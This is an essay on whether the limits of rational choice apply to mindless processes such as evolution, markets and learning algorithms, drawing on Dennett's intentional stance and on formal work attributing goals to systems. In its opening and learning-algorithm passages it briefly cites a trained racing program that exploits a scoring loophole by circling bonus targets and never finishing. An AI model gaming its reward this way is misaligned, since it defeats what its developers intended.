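# Mindless processes treated as if they followed strategies, and which limits of rational choice apply to them

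## The question and the basic terms

Biologists, economists and computer scientists often describe mindless processes as if they made choices. They say that a cactus "defends itself" with spines, or that a market "decides" that coffee costs more this month than last. They also say that a training run, the automated procedure that shapes an AI program by rewarding it for a score, "finds" a loophole. In one example, the programmers wanted a boat that wins races, but the score counted bonus targets, and the resulting program circles past the same targets and never finishes. Nobody decided on these outcomes, since the cactus has no nervous system, no trader set the market price of coffee, and the programmers intended something else.

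Agential thinking means modelling an entity or process as making a choice to achieve a goal (Veit 2021, *Agential thinking*). It closely resembles Dennett's intentional stance and often predicts well. Veit quotes the economist Ken Binmore on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Binmore observed that insects hardly think at all, so if game theory predicts their behaviour, rationality cannot be so crucial to the theory.

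Theorists of rational choice have also proved limits on what a rational agent can do, but it is much less clear how those results apply to an agent without a mind, such as a cactus. The philosopher Samir Okasha devotes the last third of a book to a related question. *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the University of Bristol's summary of the book, describes that question roughly as whether biologists, if they may treat organisms as agents, should expect evolved behaviour to match what rational choice theory prescribes. This report concerns the limits in particular, and a few terms need exact definitions first.

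### Strategy, preference and utility

A strategy is a complete rule that fixes what its holder does in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. A strategy for draughts gives a move for each position that can come up on the board, so the record of one game is not a strategy. *The basic model* (Maynard Smith, 1982) uses the same definition for animals and extends it to any trait, such as the growth form of a plant or the relative numbers of sons and daughters that a parent produces. A cactus's strategy may be "grow spines at this density, whatever is browsing nearby", which is a complete rule because it fixes the spine density for every situation.

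Some biologists use the word "strategy" differently. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* places a strategy between the genes and the finished organism. A "Hawk" strategy commits an animal to developing the body size and weapons that aggression needs, but an animal short of food may fail to develop them and switch to something else. The complete-rule definition can cover this case if the animal's condition counts as part of the situation, since "fight if well grown, otherwise yield" is also a rule.

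A preference is a ranking of options, as when someone would take tea over coffee. Theorists dispute what the ranking consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists hold that a preference is a judgement that explains a person's choices. Many economists instead use "revealed preference", which treats the ranking as just the choices themselves, or the dispositions to choose. The dispute will matter below because mindless things, such as cacti, make no judgements.

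Utility is a number assigned to each option so that higher-ranked options get higher numbers. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do, and their averages are meaningless. For example, if one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4 and another has 0 and 5, an even chance between the two options averages 3 in the first pair and 2.5 in the second. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, which is now higher than the first pair's.

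Theorists use lotteries to represent preferences with numbers that can be meaningfully averaged. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. A theorist offers her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and varies the odds until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it is 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on temperature scales, but once they are chosen, her preferences determine the other values.

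The expected utility of a lottery is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, added up:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … 

For the lottery just described that is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = 0.75, the same as Bangkok. But why should anyone rank lotteries by this sum? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered in 1944 with conditions on the ranking itself:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other.
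- Transitivity: if B ranks at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then C ranks at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B ranks at least as high as A, then mixing each of them with the same chance of the same third option leaves the order as it was.

Their theorem is that a ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function. An agent whose ranking meets the conditions behaves as if she were maximising expected utility, but she need not calculate anything, and the theorem doesn't cover how she arrives at her choices. The set of ranked lotteries must be large, because for any two lotteries in it, it must also contain every lottery that has those two as its prizes.

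### Fitness and Nash equilibrium

Biologists use fitness, the expected contribution of a type to the next generation, where game theorists use utility. If 30 of every 100 spined seedlings live to set seed, against 20 of every 100 spineless ones, and the survivors set equal amounts, the spined type is one and a half times as fit. Biologists define fitness in several ways to suit their models; *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* starts with the survival rate and then generalises. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* uses the term "fitness game" for a set of strategies together with the fitness of each strategy against each. A fitness game has the same form as a game between people, but theorists get utilities from an agent's rankings and fitness from a count of descendants, so a type can have high fitness without anyone wanting descendants.

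A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two hunters who lose sight of each other while hunting a stag. Neither can bring it down alone, but either could catch a hare alone, and each would rather share the stag than have a hare. If both keep hunting the stag, neither gains by leaving to catch a hare. If both hunt hares, neither gains by returning to the stag alone. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, although the hunters would do better with the stag.

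Players may also randomise between strategies. The biological counterpart is a population with a stable mix of strategies, as in the Hawk–Dove game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) takes from 1973 work by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight until one is hurt or backs down, while Doves retreat from a fight and share with other Doves. Suppose the resource adds 2 units of fitness and an injury removes 4. Two Hawks then average (2 − 4)/2 = −1 each, a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 and leaves the Dove 0, and two Doves get 1 each. In a population that is half Hawks, a Hawk averages ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½, and a Dove averages ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. If more than half the population are Hawks, they do worse than Doves and their share shrinks, and if fewer than half are, their share grows.

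A game theorist who asked how often two calculating opponents should each play Hawk would also arrive at one half. In general, the answer is the value of the resource divided by the cost of injury, as long as the cost is larger. But in the population, no animal has calculated anything, and none needs to randomise, because half of them always fight and the other half never do.

### Natural selection, markets and learning algorithms

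In natural selection, heritable traits vary, and the variants that persist are those whose carriers survive and leave offspring in the environment they happen to live in. Ronald Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio shows how much this process can look like planning. In many species, such as the northern elephant seal, parents produce about as many sons as daughters even though most males never mate. When females outnumber males, the average son leaves more offspring than the average daughter, so parents who tend to produce sons have more grandchildren. When males outnumber females, the advantage reverses. The ratio settles where sons and daughters yield the same number of grandchildren on average, which is also where a parent trying to have as many grandchildren as possible would be indifferent between them.

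In a market, sellers ask different prices, and firms try different products and methods. When buyers want more than is for sale at a given price, they bid the price up, and when stock piles up, sellers cut it. Prices last if people will trade at them, and firms last if they cover their costs. Unlike genes, traders have minds and plans, but none of them plans the market price. Economists also treat firms, households and whole nations as single agents. Veit's rough condition for doing so is that there be little conflict among the parts, which is hard for a market to meet because buyers and sellers want the price to move in opposite directions.

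A learning algorithm varies a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how a program turns inputs into outputs. It usually runs the program on examples, scores the results, computes which small change to each number would improve the score, makes those changes and repeats, keeping the settings that score well. Unlike natural selection, this process uses a test that people write in advance, and it calculates its changes, whereas mutations are blind. The racing program is an example of what can happen when the test doesn't match what people wanted.

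Each of these processes also has products: organisms, prices and surviving firms, and trained programs. According to Veit, Okasha thinks that biologists can often defend treating an organism as an agent but should stop treating natural selection as one. Anyone who claims that a limit on rational choice applies "to evolution" therefore has to say whether it applies to natural selection or to the organisms it produces.

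### The argument for carrying the limits over

There is a short argument that the limits apply to all of these equally:

- Premise 1: the limits on rational choice are theorems about patterns of behaviour, not about minds.
- Premise 2: a process that mimics a rational agent's strategy shows the same pattern of behaviour.
- Conclusion: the limits bind the process just as they bind the agent.

The form of the theorems supports Premise 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof starts from a relation between lotteries and assumes nothing about mental processes. The definition of a Nash equilibrium is stated in terms of strategies and payoffs, and the Hawk–Dove population satisfies it without thinking. If a proof does not depend on a mind, it is hard to see how lacking one could exempt a process from the result.

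The ordinary meaning of the terms, however, counts against applying these limits to mindless processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory reserves the word "agent" for something capable of deliberation and action. If preferences are judgements, a theorem about preferences does not apply to a thing that makes no judgements unless someone first shows that its behaviour can stand in for them. Revealed preference makes this substitution, but an axiom may lose most of its content when it is applied to behaviour instead of judgements. Completeness, for example, requires that any two options can be ranked. This is a real demand on a person's judgements, since it is doubtful that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty, but it is almost no demand on choices if something always gets chosen. The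 problem does not affect all limits equally, because some do not involve preferences, such as the fact that no guesser, with or without a mind, can expect to call more than half the tosses of a fair coin correctly.

### Two senses of "mimic"

Whether Premise 2 is a truism depends on what "mimic" means. It could mean that a process matches the rational agent in the situations that actually occur, or that it does so in every situation that could occur. We can call the first "matching on the record" and the second "matching throughout".

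A lookup table for chess shows the difference between a strategy and the moves played in a single game. The table could list White's forty moves from a game that White played perfectly, each beside the position that called for it. Against an opponent who repeats Black's moves from that game, the table plays as well as any player could. If Black tries something new on the third move, the table has no entry for the resulting position. It contains only the part of a strategy that was used in that one game, though the record of the game can't distinguish it from a perfect player.

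Computer scientists can prove that perfect play at chess requires enormous amounts of computation as the board gets larger, but the proof applies to methods that must answer any position on a board of any size. The table plays only one game, so it can play perfectly with almost no computation and not contradict the theorem. A limit proved over a whole class of problems applies only to a mimic that matches throughout the class. The limit in the coin example already holds for a single toss, so it applies to both kinds of mimic.

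The consistency axioms are also limits over a class. Transitivity relates three options, so an animal that only meets the same two kinds of flower cannot show a cycle in its choices, even if it would do so when a third kind appeared. Independence concerns mixtures of lotteries, and an organism may never face the pairs of mixtures that would test whether it satisfies the axiom. Its behaviour so far may perfectly fit both an expected-utility maximiser and several agents that violate the axioms.

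The short argument therefore needs "mimic" to have the same meaning throughout. If it means matching on the record, Premise 2 is easy to support, because selection, competition and training all keep what did well in the cases that came up. But the conclusion then doesn't follow for any limit that covers cases that never came up. If "mimic" means matching throughout, the conclusion follows, but Premise 2 becomes a strong claim about untested cases. A biologist could check that claim for the cactus by looking at what the plant grows on an island where no animal has ever browsed.

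## Dennett's intentional stance

A biologist could predict what the cactus would grow on such an island by asking what would be best for the plant there. Spines use up material, so a plant that "wanted" as many descendants as possible would grow fewer spines where no animals browse. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described this method in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and called it the intentional stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance ascribes beliefs and goals to a system, works out what it would be rational for the system to do given these, and predicts that the system will do it. Dennett compared this with two other methods of prediction, using a chess-playing computer as an example.

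### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone who takes the physical stance towards a computer predicts its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. They could in principle trace the electrical effects of each keystroke through every circuit until the computer printed its reply. This involves far too many variables to be practical, so people mostly take the physical stance towards a computer when something simple has gone wrong. For example, they can predict that it won't respond to typing because it isn't plugged in.

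The design stance is a way of predicting behavior from what the parts are for. Someone who has the program can work out the computer's next move by following the instructions by hand, without knowing anything about the wiring. People predict alarm clocks the same way, as Dennett points out in *True Believers* (1981). They expect the clock to ring at the hour they set, and they neither know nor care whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions fail when a part malfunctions. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, you can no longer predict what it will do from its design and have to go back to the physics.

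By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. But an opponent could still look for the best move in the position and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, and it assumes that the machine is working properly and that its design is good. The prediction can therefore fail even when nothing has broken. For example, the machine will give bishops away if the programmers set a bishop's value too low.

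The prediction can also fail because several moves are equally good, or because the person predicting is a weaker player than the machine. Today's chess programs play better than any human, so human opponents often can't predict a program's next move, though they can safely predict that the program will win. Even a weak player can rule out most legal moves. Dennett estimates that only about half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

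### How to make a prediction

The method has four steps:

1. Ascribe information to the system: what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been exposed to.
2. Ascribe goals to it: what it ought to want, given its needs or its purpose.
3. Work out which action would best serve those goals if the information were correct.
4. Predict that action.

Suppose a mouse sees a cat at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. We ascribe to it beliefs about where each one is, and desires to eat and to stay alive. Going right is the best action, so we predict that the mouse will go right. Dennett notes that we don't need to know anything about the mouse's training or about maze experiments.

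Dennett gives default rules for the first two steps. For beliefs, the predictor assumes the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie. For desires, the predictor starts with basic ones, such as survival and food, and then adds desires for whatever the system believes to be a good means to them. The predictor also starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate if the system's behaviour requires it.

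In 1971 Dennett held that the decision to use the intentional stance is pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong". The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when improving its program, and the physical stance when repairing it. Whether she calls what she ascribes to the computer "beliefs" or "stored information" makes no difference to the calculation. A biologist can therefore use the method to predict a cactus's behavior without attributing an inner life to it. Dennett himself applies it to plants, advising people in places with late spring storms to choose apple varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring".

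### Why expect good design in a creature nobody designed?

Programmers work hard to make a chess computer play well, so its opponents have a reason to expect good moves. Dennett argues that natural selection gives us a similar reason in the case of living things. He imagines explorers who land on a distant planet and find things that move about, multiply and decay, but otherwise resemble nothing on Earth. If these creatures evolved by natural selection, their ancestors survived because of how they were built. They should therefore respond to at least some of the more common events around them in ways that help them reproduce.

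The explorers can then work out what the creatures need, what threatens them, and what information would help them. They have to ascribe beliefs and desires together, because behaviour alone doesn't separate the two. Unless a creature believes that a pool contains water, its heading for the pool doesn't show that it wants water. Dennett accepts this circularity, and says that the creatures' evident needs, the regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption of good design constrain the ascriptions.

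This argument doesn't require the creatures to think about what they are doing. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compares rules of rational thought to the principles of aerodynamics. Birds' wings conform to those principles because selection favoured wings that worked, although no bird contains a statement of them.

However, the argument supports less than the biologist needs, because selection can only favour good responses to events that happen. A duckling follows the first moving thing it sees after hatching. In the wild this is usually its mother, so we can usually predict its behaviour by ascribing to it a desire to stay near her. But if the first moving thing is a farmer's boot, the duckling will follow that. Dennett observes that we put "believes" in scare quotes when we say that a duckling believes such a thing is its mother, and that we hedge more as behaviour becomes less adaptable.

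The cactus, too, may match what a rational agent would do only in the conditions observed so far. If its ancestors always lived among browsing animals, selection could not have favoured plants that drop their spines when the animals are gone, so the prediction that the cactus would then have fewer spines might be wrong. The argument also covers only the organisms. Treating natural selection itself as a designer with aims, as people do when they talk about "Mother Nature", is a further step.

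### Can the predictor always explain away mistakes?

When an intentional prediction fails, people rarely conclude that the system is irrational. If a man walks towards an open manhole, we assume that he hasn't seen it. If he has obviously seen it, we look for some unusual goal. An inventive enough observer could perhaps make any action look rational by choosing the right beliefs and goals, and a theorem shows that choosing the goals alone is enough. But then the assumption of rationality seems to rule nothing out. According to Dennett, the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner similarly suspected that claims about beliefs and desires are empty because they are too easy to fit to the data.

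Dennett replies that people can make intentional predictions in advance and then test them. He predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He also describes a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose for food. Suppose someone moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse had merely learned a sequence of movements, it would take four steps and jab its nose into the air, but if we ascribe to it a desire for food and a belief about where the bar is, we predict a fifth step. This is a thought experiment, but someone could run it with a real mouse to test the two predictions against each other.

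Each time a failure is explained away as an exception to the creature's rationality, the next prediction becomes harder to work out. After enough exceptions, the predictor has to give up the intentional stance and study how the creature is built. Changing the ascribed beliefs also makes prediction harder, because a strange belief needs other strange beliefs to support it. Dennett gives the example of someone who insists that a woman didn't believe her gun was loaded, and explains this by saying that she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, which is explained by some fantasy, and so on.

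This reply works for people who ascribe beliefs and goals before they see what happens, but not for those who only explain behaviour afterwards, because their ascriptions are untested. Dennett also concedes part of Skinner's point. The prediction about mathematicians would hold just as well for any Martians we could talk to, so we can't learn from its success how mathematicians work inside. He concludes that intentional theory is "vacuous as psychology", because it presupposes the rationality that psychology is supposed to explain.

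### The lectern and the Martians

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs helps people predict and explain behaviour. Ten years later he made a much stronger claim in *True Believers*, that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. On this view belief is perfectly objective, but people can detect it only by taking the intentional stance and seeing how well it works.

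Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance makes everything a believer, even the lectern he is speaking from. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, then a rational lectern would stay put, as it does. Dennett replies that this ascription gives us no predictive power that we didn't already have, because we knew the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, by contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what will happen. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a version of this reply for thermometers, on which being interpretable as having beliefs is enough for having them only when the interpretation explains a thing better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does.

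But whether an explanation is better may depend on who is using it. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour from physics alone. They would see Wall Street only as clouds of particles, yet they could calculate closing share prices days in advance. They would no more need to ascribe beliefs to us than an engineer needs to ascribe them to a thermostat. If we count as believers only because less intelligent observers need to ascribe beliefs to us as a shortcut for predicting what we do, then whether we have beliefs seems to depend on who is observing us.

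Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something that is really there. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors and correctly predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. He or another broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have gone on in the same way. All these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares, and a Martian who sees only particles doesn't know this.

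He also imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after they overhear one side of a telephone call. Mrs Gardner asks her husband whether he is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating the path of every vehicle that might have hit the car on the way.

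These examples make a good case that the pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it. They don't settle whether we should call it "belief", and Dennett accepts the odd result that even a thermostat has a minimal sort of belief. But the same device, connected to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so very little about it makes its states "about" heat. If it had more senses and could do more things, it would suit fewer other jobs. Dennett sees the difference between thermostats and people as one of degree, though a very large one.

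Recent papers on AI still disagree about whether the stance can show that something has beliefs. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) holds that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature, and asks for independent evidence. Both positions have some basis in Dennett's work. In 1971 he declined to say that the chess computer really had beliefs, but by 1981 he thought that having beliefs just meant being predictable from the intentional stance.

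### Patterns and compression

The reply to Nozick depends on there being a "real pattern" that the Martians miss, and *Real Patterns* gives a test for one. Dennett printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones to form five black bars, and a program then corrupted some of the dots at random. Noise makes up 1% of the dots in the cleanest picture and 50% in the worst, where no trace of the bars remains.

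Suppose we want to send the cleanest picture to someone. We could list the colour of every dot, which takes one bit (one yes-or-no answer) per dot, or 900 bits in total. Or we could state the rule for the bars and list the dots that break it. Let us say that stating the rule takes 50 bits in some agreed code. If 1% of the dots are wrong, there are nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to give the position of each one, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 positions, and another ten bits can say how many exceptions there are:

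50 + 10 + (9 × 10) = 150 bits

This is a sixth as long as the full list, and the receiver can still reconstruct the picture exactly. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it.

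The qualification about whether anyone can find the description matters. If 10% of the dots are wrong, listing the positions of all 90 takes 900 bits, so this method saves nothing even though the bars are still easy to see. But there are better codes. If the errors are independent, the theoretical minimum for recording them is about 0.47 bits per dot, or roughly 420 bits for the picture. With 25% of the dots wrong, the minimum rises to about 730 bits. At 50% it reaches 900, and the rule for the bars no longer shortens the description.

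Nozick's Martians are like someone who sends the full list. They get every dot right but don't use the shorter description. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone can predict this world perfectly by applying the rule. But one could also build a computer out of patterns of cells that could play chess. Someone who knew which patterns stood for which moves could predict what came next by thinking about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The intentional stance is useful here even though the physics is completely known.

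The test allows more than one real pattern in the same data. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and makes fewer. If they choose their odds sensibly, both can get rich, so both have found a real pattern. Jones and Brown might likewise ascribe different beliefs to a woman, Ella. They could disagree about what she will do next, each be right about equally often, and attribute their mistakes to noise. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment, also allows that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent.

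### Is every pattern real?

James McAllister, a philosopher of science, argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) that Dennett's test can't separate real patterns from bogus ones. We can write any set of measurements as any pattern we like plus a remainder. For example, the measurements 3, 5, 8 are the pattern 1, 2, 3 plus the remainder 2, 3, 5, and also the pattern 9, 9, 9 plus the remainder −6, −4, −1. Failing to compress the data doesn't show that a pattern is bogus, because how well a pattern compresses data depends on the noise around it, which varies from one experiment to the next. The effect of a genuine cause might shorten the description of one dataset and not another.

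McAllister argues that successful prediction can't separate real patterns from the rest either. In his view, a pattern that "fails" in new data is still there, with more noise than before, and any limit on how much noise to allow would be arbitrary. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the intentional stance to find out which structures the world contains, but less of a problem for prediction. McAllister counts a pattern as real only if it is evidence of some cause in the world, whereas Dennett's test is whether it shortens a description, and his gamblers care only about whether it wins bets. If the noise in a pattern of black and white dots rises to 50%, nobody can make money from the pattern, whether or not we call it real. The lectern's desire to stay put might be as real as the stockbroker's desire to buy shares,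 but we would still learn nothing new about the lectern from it.

Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, argues that the stance provides the best defence of the core method of mainstream microeconomics, and that economics shows how the stance can serve as a basis for behavioural science. An economist who predicts that commuters will drive less when petrol prices rise ascribes to them a desire to save money and a belief about the price. She can test the prediction by counting cars, without finding out whether any of the commuters thought about the price.

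## Why any behaviour can be given a goal, and what makes the attribution informative

If commuters drove more when petrol prices rose, an economist could still call them rational by saying they wanted to burn expensive fuel. Dennett guarded against this move by ascribing goals first and testing the ascription afterwards. Without such a test, the move works for any system. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that there are always goals and beliefs that make a system's behaviour optimal, even if the observer already knows what the system would do in every possible situation.

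### A rule and an imagined environment

McGregor and colleagues describe a system only by its outward behaviour. At each step it produces one of a finite set of outputs and receives one of a finite set of inputs. Its rule gives the probability of each output after every history that could occur, so it is a strategy that may involve chance. A simple thermostat has two inputs, "cold" and "warm", and two outputs, heater on and heater off. Its rule is to turn the heater on after a cold reading and off after a warm one.

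The observer then imagines an environment that receives the system's outputs and sends back readings. At any step, the environment may also give a success signal, which the system can't detect. The environment's workings represent the system's beliefs, and the success signal represents what it wants. The ascribed goal is for success to happen at least once, and further successes add nothing. An attribution is "permissible" if the system's rule is optimal for the imagined environment, meaning that no other rule makes success more likely. The imagined environment doesn't have to resemble the real one, since a system can have false beliefs.

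An observer of the thermostat might imagine a draughty room where each reading is cold or warm at random. The room becomes comfortable only if the heater runs after a cold reading and stays off after a warm one. A guest will look in once, at an unpredictable moment, and the thermostat succeeds if the guest finds the room comfortable. The thermostat's rule is optimal here, so the observer may say that it wants to please the guest.

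But the same rule is also optimal for a thermostat that wants the guest to be miserable and mistakes its heater for a cooler. It would run the supposed cooler in a cold room to make the room colder, and leave it off in a warm room to let the heat build up. Reversing both the goal and the belief doesn't change the behaviour, so the rule gives no reason to prefer either attribution. McGregor and colleagues regard this as a strength of their framework, because they share Dennett's view that the intentional stance is optional and think that people can also choose how to apply it.

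### Every rule is optimal for something

Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because in an environment where success is impossible, every rule has the same probability of success, zero, and so every rule is optimal. A thermostat, for example, can be treated as believing that it cannot succeed, and any behaviour is optimal given that belief.

That attribution is useless for prediction because it fits all behaviour equally well. An observer would learn more from an environment in which the system's rule is the only optimal one, because the beliefs and goal would then determine what the system does. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* gives the full proof that such an environment exists for every deterministic rule (one that involves no chance) and for no other rule.

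For a deterministic rule, the proof builds an environment in which every departure from the rule lowers the chance of success. As long as the thermostat has always followed its rule, each minute brings success with probability ¾. After its first departure, it has no further chance of success. A thermostat that never departs from the rule is certain to succeed eventually, because the probability of having had no success after *n* minutes is (¼)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. A thermostat that first departs in the tenth minute has had ten chances, so it fails with probability (¼)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The original rule is the only optimal one because any loss, however small, makes a departure worse than following the rule.

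The figure needn't be exactly ¾, but it can't be 1. If success were certain in the first minute, nothing the thermostat did afterwards would matter, and many rules would do equally well. The environment must also keep every reading possible at every step, or it would never test how the thermostat responds to a reading that had been ruled out.

The other half of the proof concerns rules that involve chance. Suppose a faulty thermostat turns the heater on after its first cold reading with probability 0.7. Its probability of success is a weighted average of the probabilities it would have if it always turned the heater on at that point (weight 0.7) and if it never did (weight 0.3). An average can't be higher than both of the numbers being averaged, so one of these alternatives must do at least as well as the faulty thermostat. Therefore, even if the faulty rule is optimal, it can't be the only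 optimal rule.

The lectern from Dennett's lecture is deterministic, so it passes too. If we attribute to it the belief that the slightest movement would destroy its chances for ever, staying put is its only optimal rule. McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to identify agents by some special feature of their behaviour. However, an observer must write out the system's whole rule before describing the punishing environment, so the attribution is no shorter than the rule and fails Dennett's test for a real pattern. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such attributions will rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent, but their framework cannot rank permissible attributions.

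Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves much less freedom in assigning utilities, because a ranking of lotteries fixes them except for the zero and the unit. McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour alone, and the environments that single out one rule can differ in almost every respect. For example, the same thermostat can be interpreted as kind or malicious.

The theorem also affects the argument that limits on rational choice apply to mindless processes. Saying that a cactus behaves like a rational agent rules out no deterministic behaviour unless the speaker also specifies the agent's goal and environment. Even something that trades in circles and loses money each time round is optimal for an environment that rewards trading in circles. To derive a limit, a biologist must specify the goal independently of the behaviour, for example as the number of descendants.

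### Beliefs that ignore past success

A rational agent's beliefs should change as it learns, so an observer who ascribes beliefs to a system at one moment needs to know what to ascribe at the next. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can update the ascribed beliefs this way, but only by also assuming that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has.

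Suppose Ruth wants a friend to hear some news at least once. She posts a letter to his house, where he is with probability 0.9. Otherwise he is at a cabin and does not get the letter. She can now make one phone call. She should ring the cabin, even though he is probably at the house, because if he is at the house he already knows. Ringing the cabin raises the probability that he hears the news from 0.9 to 1, while ringing the house leaves it unchanged. By ringing the cabin, she acts as if she were sure that he is there, which is what she would believe if she learned that her letter had failed.

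The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a system's rule is optimal at the start but its later part is not optimal for the updated environment. Then another continuation does better. Replacing the later part of the rule with that continuation gives a higher overall probability of success, so the original rule was not optimal.

An observer who prefers ordinary updating can keep it by ascribing a goal that can be achieved only once. Under this attribution, Ruth is 90% confident that her friend is at the house and wants him to hear the news for the first time. She rings the cabin because a call to the house could achieve nothing new. The two attributions differ on where Ruth thinks her friend is, but they predict the same call.

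### The absent-minded driver

Splicing requires a system that can behave one way early and another way later. A system with too little memory can't always do this, and when it can't, both the updating result and the result about random rules can fail. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, a puzzle Piccione and Rubinstein published in 1997.

A man drives home along a motorway with two exits that look the same to him. Turning off at the first exit is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But suppose he continues with probability *p* each time he comes to an exit:

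expected payoff = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, so he should continue with probability ⅔, which gives him 4/3 on average. Every other memoryless rule gives him less, so the only optimal one here is random.

The averaging argument fails because the driver's rule is not an average of the two deterministic rules open to him. If he tossed a coin before setting out and then always turned off or always continued, he would get between 0 and 1 on average. By randomising afresh at each exit, he sometimes continues at the first and turns off at the second, which neither deterministic rule does. A driver with a memory could plan to do that and get 4.

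If the payoffs are divided by four, they can be treated as probabilities of success: 0, 1 and ¼. Once the driver has passed an exit, the updated environment puts him at the second one, where turning off is certain to succeed. But he still continues with probability ⅔, so his chance of success from there is only ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ¼ = ½, and his behaviour no longer fits the updated beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* shows the same failure in a variant where only the second exit counts as success and the best rule is to continue half the time.

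An observer can still treat the driver as rational by attributing the same belief to him at every exit. Over many trips he reaches the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of the exits he meets are first exits. Suppose that at each exit he believes there is a three-fifths chance that it is the first, and expects to follow his rule afterwards. Turning off is worth nothing at the first exit and 4 at the second, or ⅖ × 4 = 1.6 on average. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, or ⅗ × 2 + ⅖ × 1 = 1.6 on average. The two averages are equal, so he loses nothing by randomising.

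Updating can fail even without random choice. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* also describes a deterministic machine with a fixed number of memory states. To have any chance of success, it must open with a special action, and after that it should copy each input it receives. Producing the special action uses one of its memory states, so it can never copy perfectly. The paper argues informally, without a full proof, that this machine was the best one available at the start. After the opening move, however, a slightly different machine would do better in the updated environment.

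Many mindless systems are in the same position as the absent-minded driver. A thermostat without a clock or a memory can't distinguish between two occasions with the same reading, even if responding differently would be useful. Random behaviour may therefore be the best such a system can do.

### Looking for beliefs inside the system

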